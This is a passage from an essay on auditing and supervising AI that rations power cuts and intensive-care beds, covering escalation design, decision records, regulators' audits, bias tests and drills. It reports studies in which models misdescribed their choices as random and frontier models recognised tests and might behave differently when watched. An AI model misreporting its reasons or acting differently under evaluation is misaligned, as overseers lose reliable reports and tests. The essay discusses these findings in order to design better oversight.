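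The benefit of AI advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. In a control room, the less experienced person is often the deputy on the night shift, who would benefit most from good software but would probably also be the most likely to be misled by bad software.

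### Grid experts and a machine-learning tool

Two small studies at PNNL looked at how grid experts work with AI. The first, *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022), tested whether an expert could learn to predict a tool's mistakes. The tool classified disturbances on the eastern US grid as generator failures or other events, and was right 85% of the time. The expert, a former trainer of control-room operators, studied 62 events and could see whether the tool had been right on each. He noticed that it often raised false alarms when the signal had a spike, a bump or distortion. He then spent three hours rating how likely the tool was to be right on 62 new events.

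The expert's ratings did not significantly predict the tool's errors. The tool's own confidence score did, and averaging it with the expert's ratings improved the prediction somewhat. Averaging it with a novice's ratings did not, so the expert probably had information that the tool lacked. This is weak evidence because it comes from one expert and 62 events.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory made stronger claims in its press release, *Want Better AI?* (2023). It announced that people had predicted the system's performance more accurately and that, in some analyses, a human score had doubled the accuracy of the confidence score. The team may have had newer analyses, but the 2022 results do not support these claims. A utility that relied on the press release might assume that a few hours of training would teach its dispatchers when to distrust their software.

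In the second study, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave one experienced power engineer faults to resolve in a simulated control room, with and without a tool that recommended actions. He often disregarded its advice and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge. The tool made no significant difference to his speed or to the number of actions he took, and his heart rate suggested slightly more mental effort when he had it.

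He had good reasons to ignore the tool. It was an early prototype whose recommendations departed from normal practice. It also identified places by the numbers used in computer models, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. The study shows that a person can stay fully in charge and get nothing from the software, but with only one participant, it cannot show how often operators would reject good advice.

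### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks results like the radiologists' undermine a whole approach to regulation. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that the policies assume people can do this well, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. The requirement then also does harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, and the agency and the supplier can blame that person when a mistake gets through.

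Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. For a utility, this might mean planting wrong recommendations in drills and publishing how many its dispatchers caught. If the software picks a harmful circuit once in every 50 cuts and dispatchers catch half of these, one cut in 100 still does harm that the priority list was meant to prevent. A regulator needs a measurement of that rate to decide whether it is acceptable.

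Doctors in the cardiology trial caught most of the errors, which is one reply to Green. A defender of oversight could also argue that it makes someone answerable for the cuts, but that doesn't justify oversight that is only nominal.

Green's argument counts against adopting a system until its human supervision works. It does not support full automation, because removing people who supervise a system badly leaves the system's errors in place. The argument is strongest where reviewers are rushed. In a comment reported by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

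### Time, workload and the power to refuse

An escalation works only if someone can notice the question, check it, answer it and have the answer carried out before the deadline. Grid operators already build in extra time for other tasks. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators have to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes but in practice do it every five minutes, which leaves them time to fix the software if it fails.

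The number of questions matters as much as the time each one takes. Suppose a dispatcher needs an average of two minutes to check a doubtful circuit. At 20 questions an hour, the dispatcher is busy two-thirds of the time. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before the dispatcher starts on a question:

wait = checking time × b / (1 − b)

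where b is the share of time the dispatcher is busy. At 20 questions an hour, the wait is four minutes. At 27 an hour, b rises to 0.9 and the wait to 18 minutes, so a third more questions make people wait more than four times as long. If a second dispatcher shares the same queue, the wait at 27 an hour falls to about half a minute.

But a second person is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and illness. A small utility could share an on-call deputy with its neighbours, provided they didn't all need the deputy at the same time, such as during a storm.

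The engineer's trouble with numbered substations suggests that a question about a circuit should include the circuit's ordinary name, what it feeds and when someone last updated that record, along with the replacement circuit and the fallback. The dispatcher also needs a way to check the most important fact without using the software, such as a telephone number for the shelter.

Operators' decisions also depend on experience. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators usually recognise a situation from past cases, think of one response, test it in their heads or on a simulator, and move on to another only if it fails. This is fast and works well for familiar faults, but few operators have ever ordered a large cut, so they have little experience to draw on unless they practise.

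Operators also see customers differently from how a regulator might. Comparing engineers with operators, Anderson and colleagues summarize the operators' attitude to customer reliability as "Customer load is just a tool." That attitude is right for someone who has minutes to save a grid, but it is also a good reason to have someone else set the order of priority beforehand.

Finally, the person must have the authority to refuse. On the North American grid, a reliability coordinator oversees a region, and the transmission operators there must follow its directives. If the coordinator tells an operator to cut 100 megawatts, the operator cannot decide to cut 90. The operator therefore needs the power to reject a circuit but not to change the amount, and the software should offer a replacement circuit on the same screen as the reject button.

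### A power line and a hospital bed

The table shows how a utility and a hospital might arrange this. The grid case is invented but uses a real deadline. If the flow of power exceeds a limit that protects the region from cascading outages, operators have 15 minutes to correct it, by cutting off customers if necessary. The hospital case uses Maryland's scoring system and the response times in the state's plan for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body.

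| | Overloaded power line | Last intensive-care bed |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | Lead operator | Triage officer, who treats neither patient |
| Deputy | Shift supervisor | Another intensive-care doctor on call |
| Time to answer | Three minutes, then two for the deputy | 30 minutes, then 30 for the deputy |
| What the decider may refuse | Any circuit, if another replaces it | The software's ranking, with a recorded reason |
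| If nobody answers | Cut the first circuit on a reserve list | Hold the bed and call the hospital's incident commander |

On the grid, the coordinator spends the first five minutes trying other remedies, then orders the utility to cut 100 megawatts. The software has a list of ten circuits of 10 megawatts each, which the lead operator checked that afternoon. It disconnects nine of them at once. The city registered a shelter on the tenth an hour ago, so the software asks the lead operator whether to disconnect it, since the operator may know that the shelter has its own generator.

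If the lead operator hasn't answered by minute eight, the question goes to the shift supervisor. At minute ten, the software follows the fallback rule by sparing the shelter and cutting the first reserve circuit, which the operator also approved that afternoon. Switching takes a minute, leaving four minutes to spare. If the reserve list has run out, the software cuts the shelter's circuit and alerts the emergency services, because the shelter would lose power anyway if the grid collapsed.

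The supervisor sits in the same room and may be dealing with the same alarms, so the utility should relieve the supervisor of other duties during a cut or choose a deputy elsewhere. PJM's five-minute limit would leave no time to ask one person after the other, so both should get the question at once.

The hospital has 40 intensive-care beds. Maryland's plan starts triage when 5% of beds are free, which is two here, so the triage officer is already on duty when only one remains. A man and a woman on ordinary wards will both need that last bed within a day. The software gives each of them 30 points for needing treatment that only intensive care can provide and 15 for needing close monitoring. It adds 30 for the man's high chance of surviving to discharge and 15 for the woman's moderate chance, which brings him to 75 points and her to 60.

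The triage officer telephones the woman's doctor and learns that her record still lists a serious diagnosis that later tests ruled out. Her chance of survival is high, so she also has 75 points. Maryland breaks this tie by waiting time, and she has waited longer, so she gets the bed. The software had added the points correctly, so an officer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the wrong patient.

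Both patients can wait, so if neither the officer nor the deputy answers within an hour, the hospital can leave the bed empty while the incident commander finds another doctor to decide. The grid, by contrast, has to fall back on a rule that a person approved earlier. The hospital also has time for an appeal, for which Maryland's ECMO plan sets a target of one hour.

If one of the patients suddenly gets worse, the doctor at the bedside should move that patient into the bed without waiting for anyone. Maryland's plan allows this in an emergency, even though a treating doctor then makes the choice.

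## Auditing an AI that carries out rationing

In the Maryland example, a telephone call revealed the out-of-date diagnosis before the wrong patient got the bed. A dispatcher can't call about each of several hundred circuits, so some mistakes will be found only if someone checks afterwards. An auditor who did not make the decisions has to establish whether the AI applied the approved rule, whether it escalated the decisions it should have, and whether any group lost more than the rule implies.

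A utility might assure its regulator that "a person approves every departure from the list". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the auditor will reach a verdict. The utility could instead claim that in January its software skipped a listed circuit only when version 3 of the rule allowed it or the lead operator had approved it beforehand. A single skip that met neither condition would contradict this claim. To support it, the auditor would need evidence that the records cover every skip and that each one complied. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor returns the verdict "undecidable" and states what is missing.

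Zhao also distinguishes confirmation from authorisation. In a hypothetical case, an agent emails a document to a press address after its user clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The email breaks the firm's policy because the server that issues permissions has none for sending that document to that recipient. Similarly, a dispatcher who types "OK" to an assistant has not clearly approved sparing circuit 12 and cutting circuit 31. The approval should name both circuits and be stored in a system that the AI can't write to.

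### The record of one decision

An auditor who wants to reconstruct that choice needs something like the record below. The entries are invented.

| Part of the record | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 megawatts ordered; city register shows a new shelter on circuit 12 | Grid control system and city |
| Rule and software | Rule version 3; model version and settings | Utility's configuration system |
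| Options considered | Cut 12, or spare it and cut 31 | The AI |
| Who was asked | Lead operator, at 18:04:10 | Messaging system |
| Answer | Spare 12 and cut 31, at 18:06:25 | Approval system, under the operator's login |
| Time taken | 2 minutes 15 seconds | Calculated from the two times above |
| Action | Circuit 31 off at 18:07:02 | Circuit breaker's own log |

Ordinary logs often leave out the options an AI had. *Brain API* (2026) compares a full decision record with the log of a conventional checker, which receives one proposed action and accepts or rejects it. An auditor could answer all six of the researchers' questions from the record alone, but only two from the log. The researchers chose the questions and designed the system that did well on them, so the score is flattering. Still, the options matter in rationing because sparing one circuit means cutting another. *The 2026 Singapore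 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log the plans an agent rejected.

The AI's explanation of its choice can't replace this record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, points out that a rationale is only what the agent claims about its reasons. In KillBench, some models described their picks as random when they were not. The survey also warns that an auditor who replays a decision may get a different answer. Without the model version and settings, the auditor can't tell whether the difference comes from chance, an update or a changed input. The chance of a different answer on replay is one more reason to have ordinary software do the rule's arithmetic.

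Few utilities seem close to this standard. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI had used, how it had acted or why. This is only one person's judgement, but a utility in that position could not show that its software had followed any rule. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

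### Records that survive the emergency

Records are most likely to go missing during an emergency, when computers and networks are also failing. Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But the chain doesn't reveal whether the newest entries are missing, because the codes in the remaining entries still match.

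Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that approves or denies an agent's commands and saves each decision before sending it. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system, and found no delivered decision missing from the log. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. With that setting, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed its check.

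The log was also an unreliable record of what happened. About 3.6% of the decisions reached the agent after its two-second deadline, so the log contained approvals for commands that may never have run. An auditor of load shedding should therefore compare the AI's log with breaker logs or customers' smart meter readings, which the AI doesn't write. This would also reveal any power cuts missing from the AI's log.

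Designers must decide what the software does when it can't save a record. Shaw's system can either refuse the command or let it run and mark the gap in the log. Refusing suits an office agent, but a utility ordered to cut power within five minutes might bring down the grid by waiting for its database. The utility could let the software keep cutting listed circuits, marking each gap, but forbid it to depart from the list until the log works again. Saving a record before running each command is fast enough in either case. On a single laptop, Shaw's system typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for one organisation and answered 99% of them within half a second.

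### New York's audit of its utilities

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened what *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes as an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities. The utilities had 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI, along with their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common frameworks for governing AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must also state what kind of model they use and report twice a year.

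The deadline fell in mid-November, and as of early December the commission does not appear to have published any findings. The order gives some examples of how utilities use AI, according to Utility Dive. They use it to predict outages and electricity use, and National Grid uses a system to find room on the grid for large new customers. Con Edison said it uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment problems. None of these uses involves deciding who loses power in a shortage.

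Even a complete inventory would only list the systems that exist. The commission would still need decision records to find out how any of them had treated customers. The inventory may well be incomplete too, judging by New York's separate inventory of AI at state agencies. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of about 100 agencies had reported any programs, 19 in total. The list omitted facial-recognition software that the motor-vehicle department had used since 2010, and the state had not independently validated the entries.

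Part of the problem was that agencies could interpret the reporting rules differently. A utility could similarly leave a load-shedding program out of its report because its engineers think of it as ordinary software. The commission could avoid this by asking which programs can open a breaker, rank customers or recommend doing either, whatever the utility calls them.

The Arizona Corporation Commission began earlier, in March, but asked for less. It invited power, gas and larger water companies to describe their use of AI in areas such as forecasting and storm response, and planned a workshop by the end of the year (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026).

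### When the auditor cannot keep up

An auditor may not have time to read an AI's records, even if they are perfect. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Paul-Peter Arslan simulated a disaster in which patients arrive needing scarce hospital beds. The simulation ran for 192 episodes and produced 2,304 paired cases, in which the two patients differed only in a trait such as nationality or religion. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the two patients had different outcomes.

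In half the episodes, one agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, nine agents divided the work, with four assessing, three allocating and two auditing. Dividing the work made no measurable difference to bias, which affected 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine, a gap that may be due to chance.

Arslan checked decisions against five policies, including non-discrimination and traceability. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. Some of the auditors' flags may have been false alarms, but an agent that almost never objects to its own decisions is of little use as an auditor.

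Arslan then overloaded the auditors by limiting them to one review per turn. The share of biased outcomes they caught is the share they reviewed multiplied by the share they recognised among those:

| Auditors | Reviewed | Recognised when reviewed | Caught overall | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Overloaded, first come first served | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
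| Overloaded, risky cases first | 91.7% | about 86% | 79.2% | 20.8% |

The overloaded auditors judged cases about as well as before but reached fewer of them. Reviewing risky cases first (refusals and decisions whose stated reason mentioned a protected trait) restored most of the lost coverage, a statistically significant improvement. The auditors also caught more problems, but that increase was not statistically significant.

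The percentages imply only about 32 biased pairs in the overloaded runs and perhaps 24 in the reordered ones. Arslan worked alone, with invented patients and one older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the bias rates are weak evidence about current systems. The lesson about the queue is more likely to carry over, because any kind of auditor misses what it doesn't review.

A utility would need signs of risk other than refusals, since every cut is a refusal. It could start by reviewing departures from the list, circuits that have already lost power that season and circuits whose records are old. It should also review a random sample of the remaining decisions, or it would miss any bias that shows none of these signs. Software can now read every decision in a shortage for little money, which would leave people free to check the sample. It would be better for this software to use a different model from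 the one that made the decisions, because two copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

### Tests before deployment

Before a utility lets the software control anything, it can test the software on past emergencies. It could feed in the minute-by-minute readings from Texas in February 2021, along with the critical-load lists from that time, and see whether the software flags the gas sites missing from those lists. The test also needs a simulated grid, because once the software cuts a different circuit than the operators did, the historical readings no longer show what would have happened next. A language model's training data may include accounts of the Texas storm, so testers should change the names and dates.

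Auditors can test whether the software follows the rule by giving it pairs of cases that differ in only one detail. Some pairs should differ in something the rule ignores, such as the neighbourhood's name or whether a household has a phone number on file, to check that the decision stays the same. Others should differ in something that matters under the rule, such as a newly opened shelter, to check that the software responds.

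Finding no failures in a small number of tests proves little. If the software fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Twelve tests without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 22%. It takes 59 clean tests to rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. A computer can run 299 simulated tests overnight, but a utility that orders a large cut once in a decade will never accumulate 59 real ones. A single emergency may involve decisions about hundreds of circuits, but those decisions aren't independent, because one outdated register can cause errors in all of them.

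### Drills that look like ordinary work

An AI that can tell a test from real service may behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish tests from real use well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how an AI would behave in a blackout, although recognising a test doesn't necessarily mean behaving better in it.

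Researchers try to make tests more like real use by building them from real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays a real agent's session and adds the test at the end. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), replayed traffic came much closer to real use than traditional tests did, and three measures of test awareness were all within 2.6 times their real-world rates.

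A utility could run its drills in much the same way. On an ordinary winter evening, it would run a copy of the software on live data, with the commands disconnected from the breakers. After an hour, the copy would receive an order to cut power to a list of circuits and a notice that a shelter had opened on one of them. The AI should ask the lead operator what to do, and neither of them would have been warned of the drill. The testers would record whom the AI asked, how long the answer took and what it did while waiting.

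In some drills, nobody should answer the AI, so that it has to use the fallback rule. Others should involve a case the rationing rule already covers, because otherwise an AI that referred every case to a person would pass. The testers should keep invented shelters out of the live register, and someone must be able to stop the drill if a real emergency begins.

Drills like these matter more than written questions about escalation, because models escalate less often when they act than when they judge a proposed action. But even in a well-disguised drill, rationing may look like a test to the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an artificial setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. If the task is the cause, the model will probably be suspicious in real use too, so the drill can still be a fair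 guide to how it will behave.

This also means an AI might mistake a real blackout for a drill. A utility can check whether that would matter by running the same drill in two versions, telling the AI that it is a drill in only one of them. If the AI escalates less often in one version than in the other, its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is in a drill, and the utility should not let it act alone until the developer has fixed this.

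### Comparing who went without

After a real shortage, the auditor can compare outage hours by neighbourhood. Unequal hours alone don't show that the AI did anything wrong, because a rule that spares hospitals also spares their neighbours. The auditor should run the approved rule again on the information available that day, then compare the result with the actual cuts. In this invented example, the two neighbourhoods have the same number of homes:

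| Neighbourhood | Hours without power under the rule | Actual hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, which shares circuits with a hospital | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| South | 7 | 8 | +1 |

South lost power for five hours longer than North. The rule accounts for three of those hours, and the commission that approved it should judge whether they are fair. The other two came from how the software or the operators carried out the rule, and the auditor should look for their cause in the decision records. The auditor can use the breakers' logs to exclude outages caused by storm damage, which researchers studying the Texas blackouts could not fully separate from ordered cuts.

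Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose the rule treats 20 circuits as equal, ten of them in South, and the software cuts eight. A fair draw would take seven or more of the eight from South only about 1% of the time, so that result would deserve an investigation. But an auditor who made 50 independent comparisons of this kind would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one result that unusual by luck. The auditor should choose the main comparisons before seeing the data and treat any others as leads.

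Hospitals can compare admissions to intensive care between groups of patients with the same priority score. This would miss bias in the score itself, such as the points a patient gets for being unable to speak. It would also miss patients whom nobody referred for triage, so the auditor needs the records of everyone sick enough to be considered. Most hospitals will have too few such patients in one surge to detect anything but a large difference. Pooling cases across a state would help if the hospitals used the same rule.

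### Who audits and what to publish

The utility should check its own system continually, but it has an interest in finding nothing wrong, and so does the software supplier. The formal audit should go to someone neither can dismiss, such as the state commission or an outside firm that the commission appoints. FERC and NERC set a good precedent when they jointly investigated the Texas blackouts after the 2021 storm and criticised the utilities' plans. But a commission that approved the rule may be reluctant to find it unfair, so outside researchers should be able to repeat the comparison between neighbourhoods.

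The public can audit the AI's rationing only if the utility publishes the rule, the total amount cut and the hours lost in each neighbourhood. The utility could also publish how many questions the AI asked, how often and how quickly people answered, and how the system performed in drills. It can withhold the map of which circuit feeds which critical site, since an attacker could use it. In its published figures, a hospital should combine groups so small that readers could identify a patient.

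A utility should disclose how much information it withholds. New York's agencies could ask to keep AI tools out of the public inventory for privacy or safety reasons, and Zou found that nobody outside the government could tell how many they had left out. When an agency lists no AI tools, readers can't tell whether it has none or has withheld them.

### Complaints and compensation

A household that loses power usually can't tell whether the software followed the rule. It should be able to ask the utility why it was cut off, get an answer based on the decision record, and complain to the commission if the answer is unsatisfactory. But Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The contract with the software supplier should therefore give the utility the full records, including the model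 version, for at least as long as customers can complain.

If the software broke the rule, the household should get compensation for what it lost. If the record is missing, nobody can establish whether the software broke the rule. The commission could then presume the household is right, because the utility was responsible for keeping the record. Some households that the software treated correctly would also get compensation, but utilities would have a strong reason to keep good records.

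Households that the software cut off correctly have a weaker claim to compensation, though they did lose power so that others could keep it. A flat credit on their next bill would share that burden. If a city cut off 30,000 of its 100,000 homes for three hours and credited each one $5 an hour, the total would be $450,000, or $4.50 for each home in the city. But a utility that pays by the home would save money by cutting circuits with fewer homes, whatever the rule required, so the credit should stay out of the software's objective function.

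A bill credit does not make up for the harm to someone whose oxygen machine stopped in a power cut. The courts may not provide a remedy either. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, held that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, was immune from damages claims. A legislature that wants these people compensated may therefore have to set up a fund. Patients refused a hospital bed need an appeal that is decided while a bed could still help them. If a patient has died, the family should be able to get an independent review of the record.

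Complaints about the rule itself should go to the body that sets the order of priority, in time for it to change the rule before the next winter. All complaints should also go to the auditor. If the AI fails to detect that a circuit supplies a clinic, its log will show no escalation, and the clinic's complaint may be the only evidence that the AI should have escalated the case.
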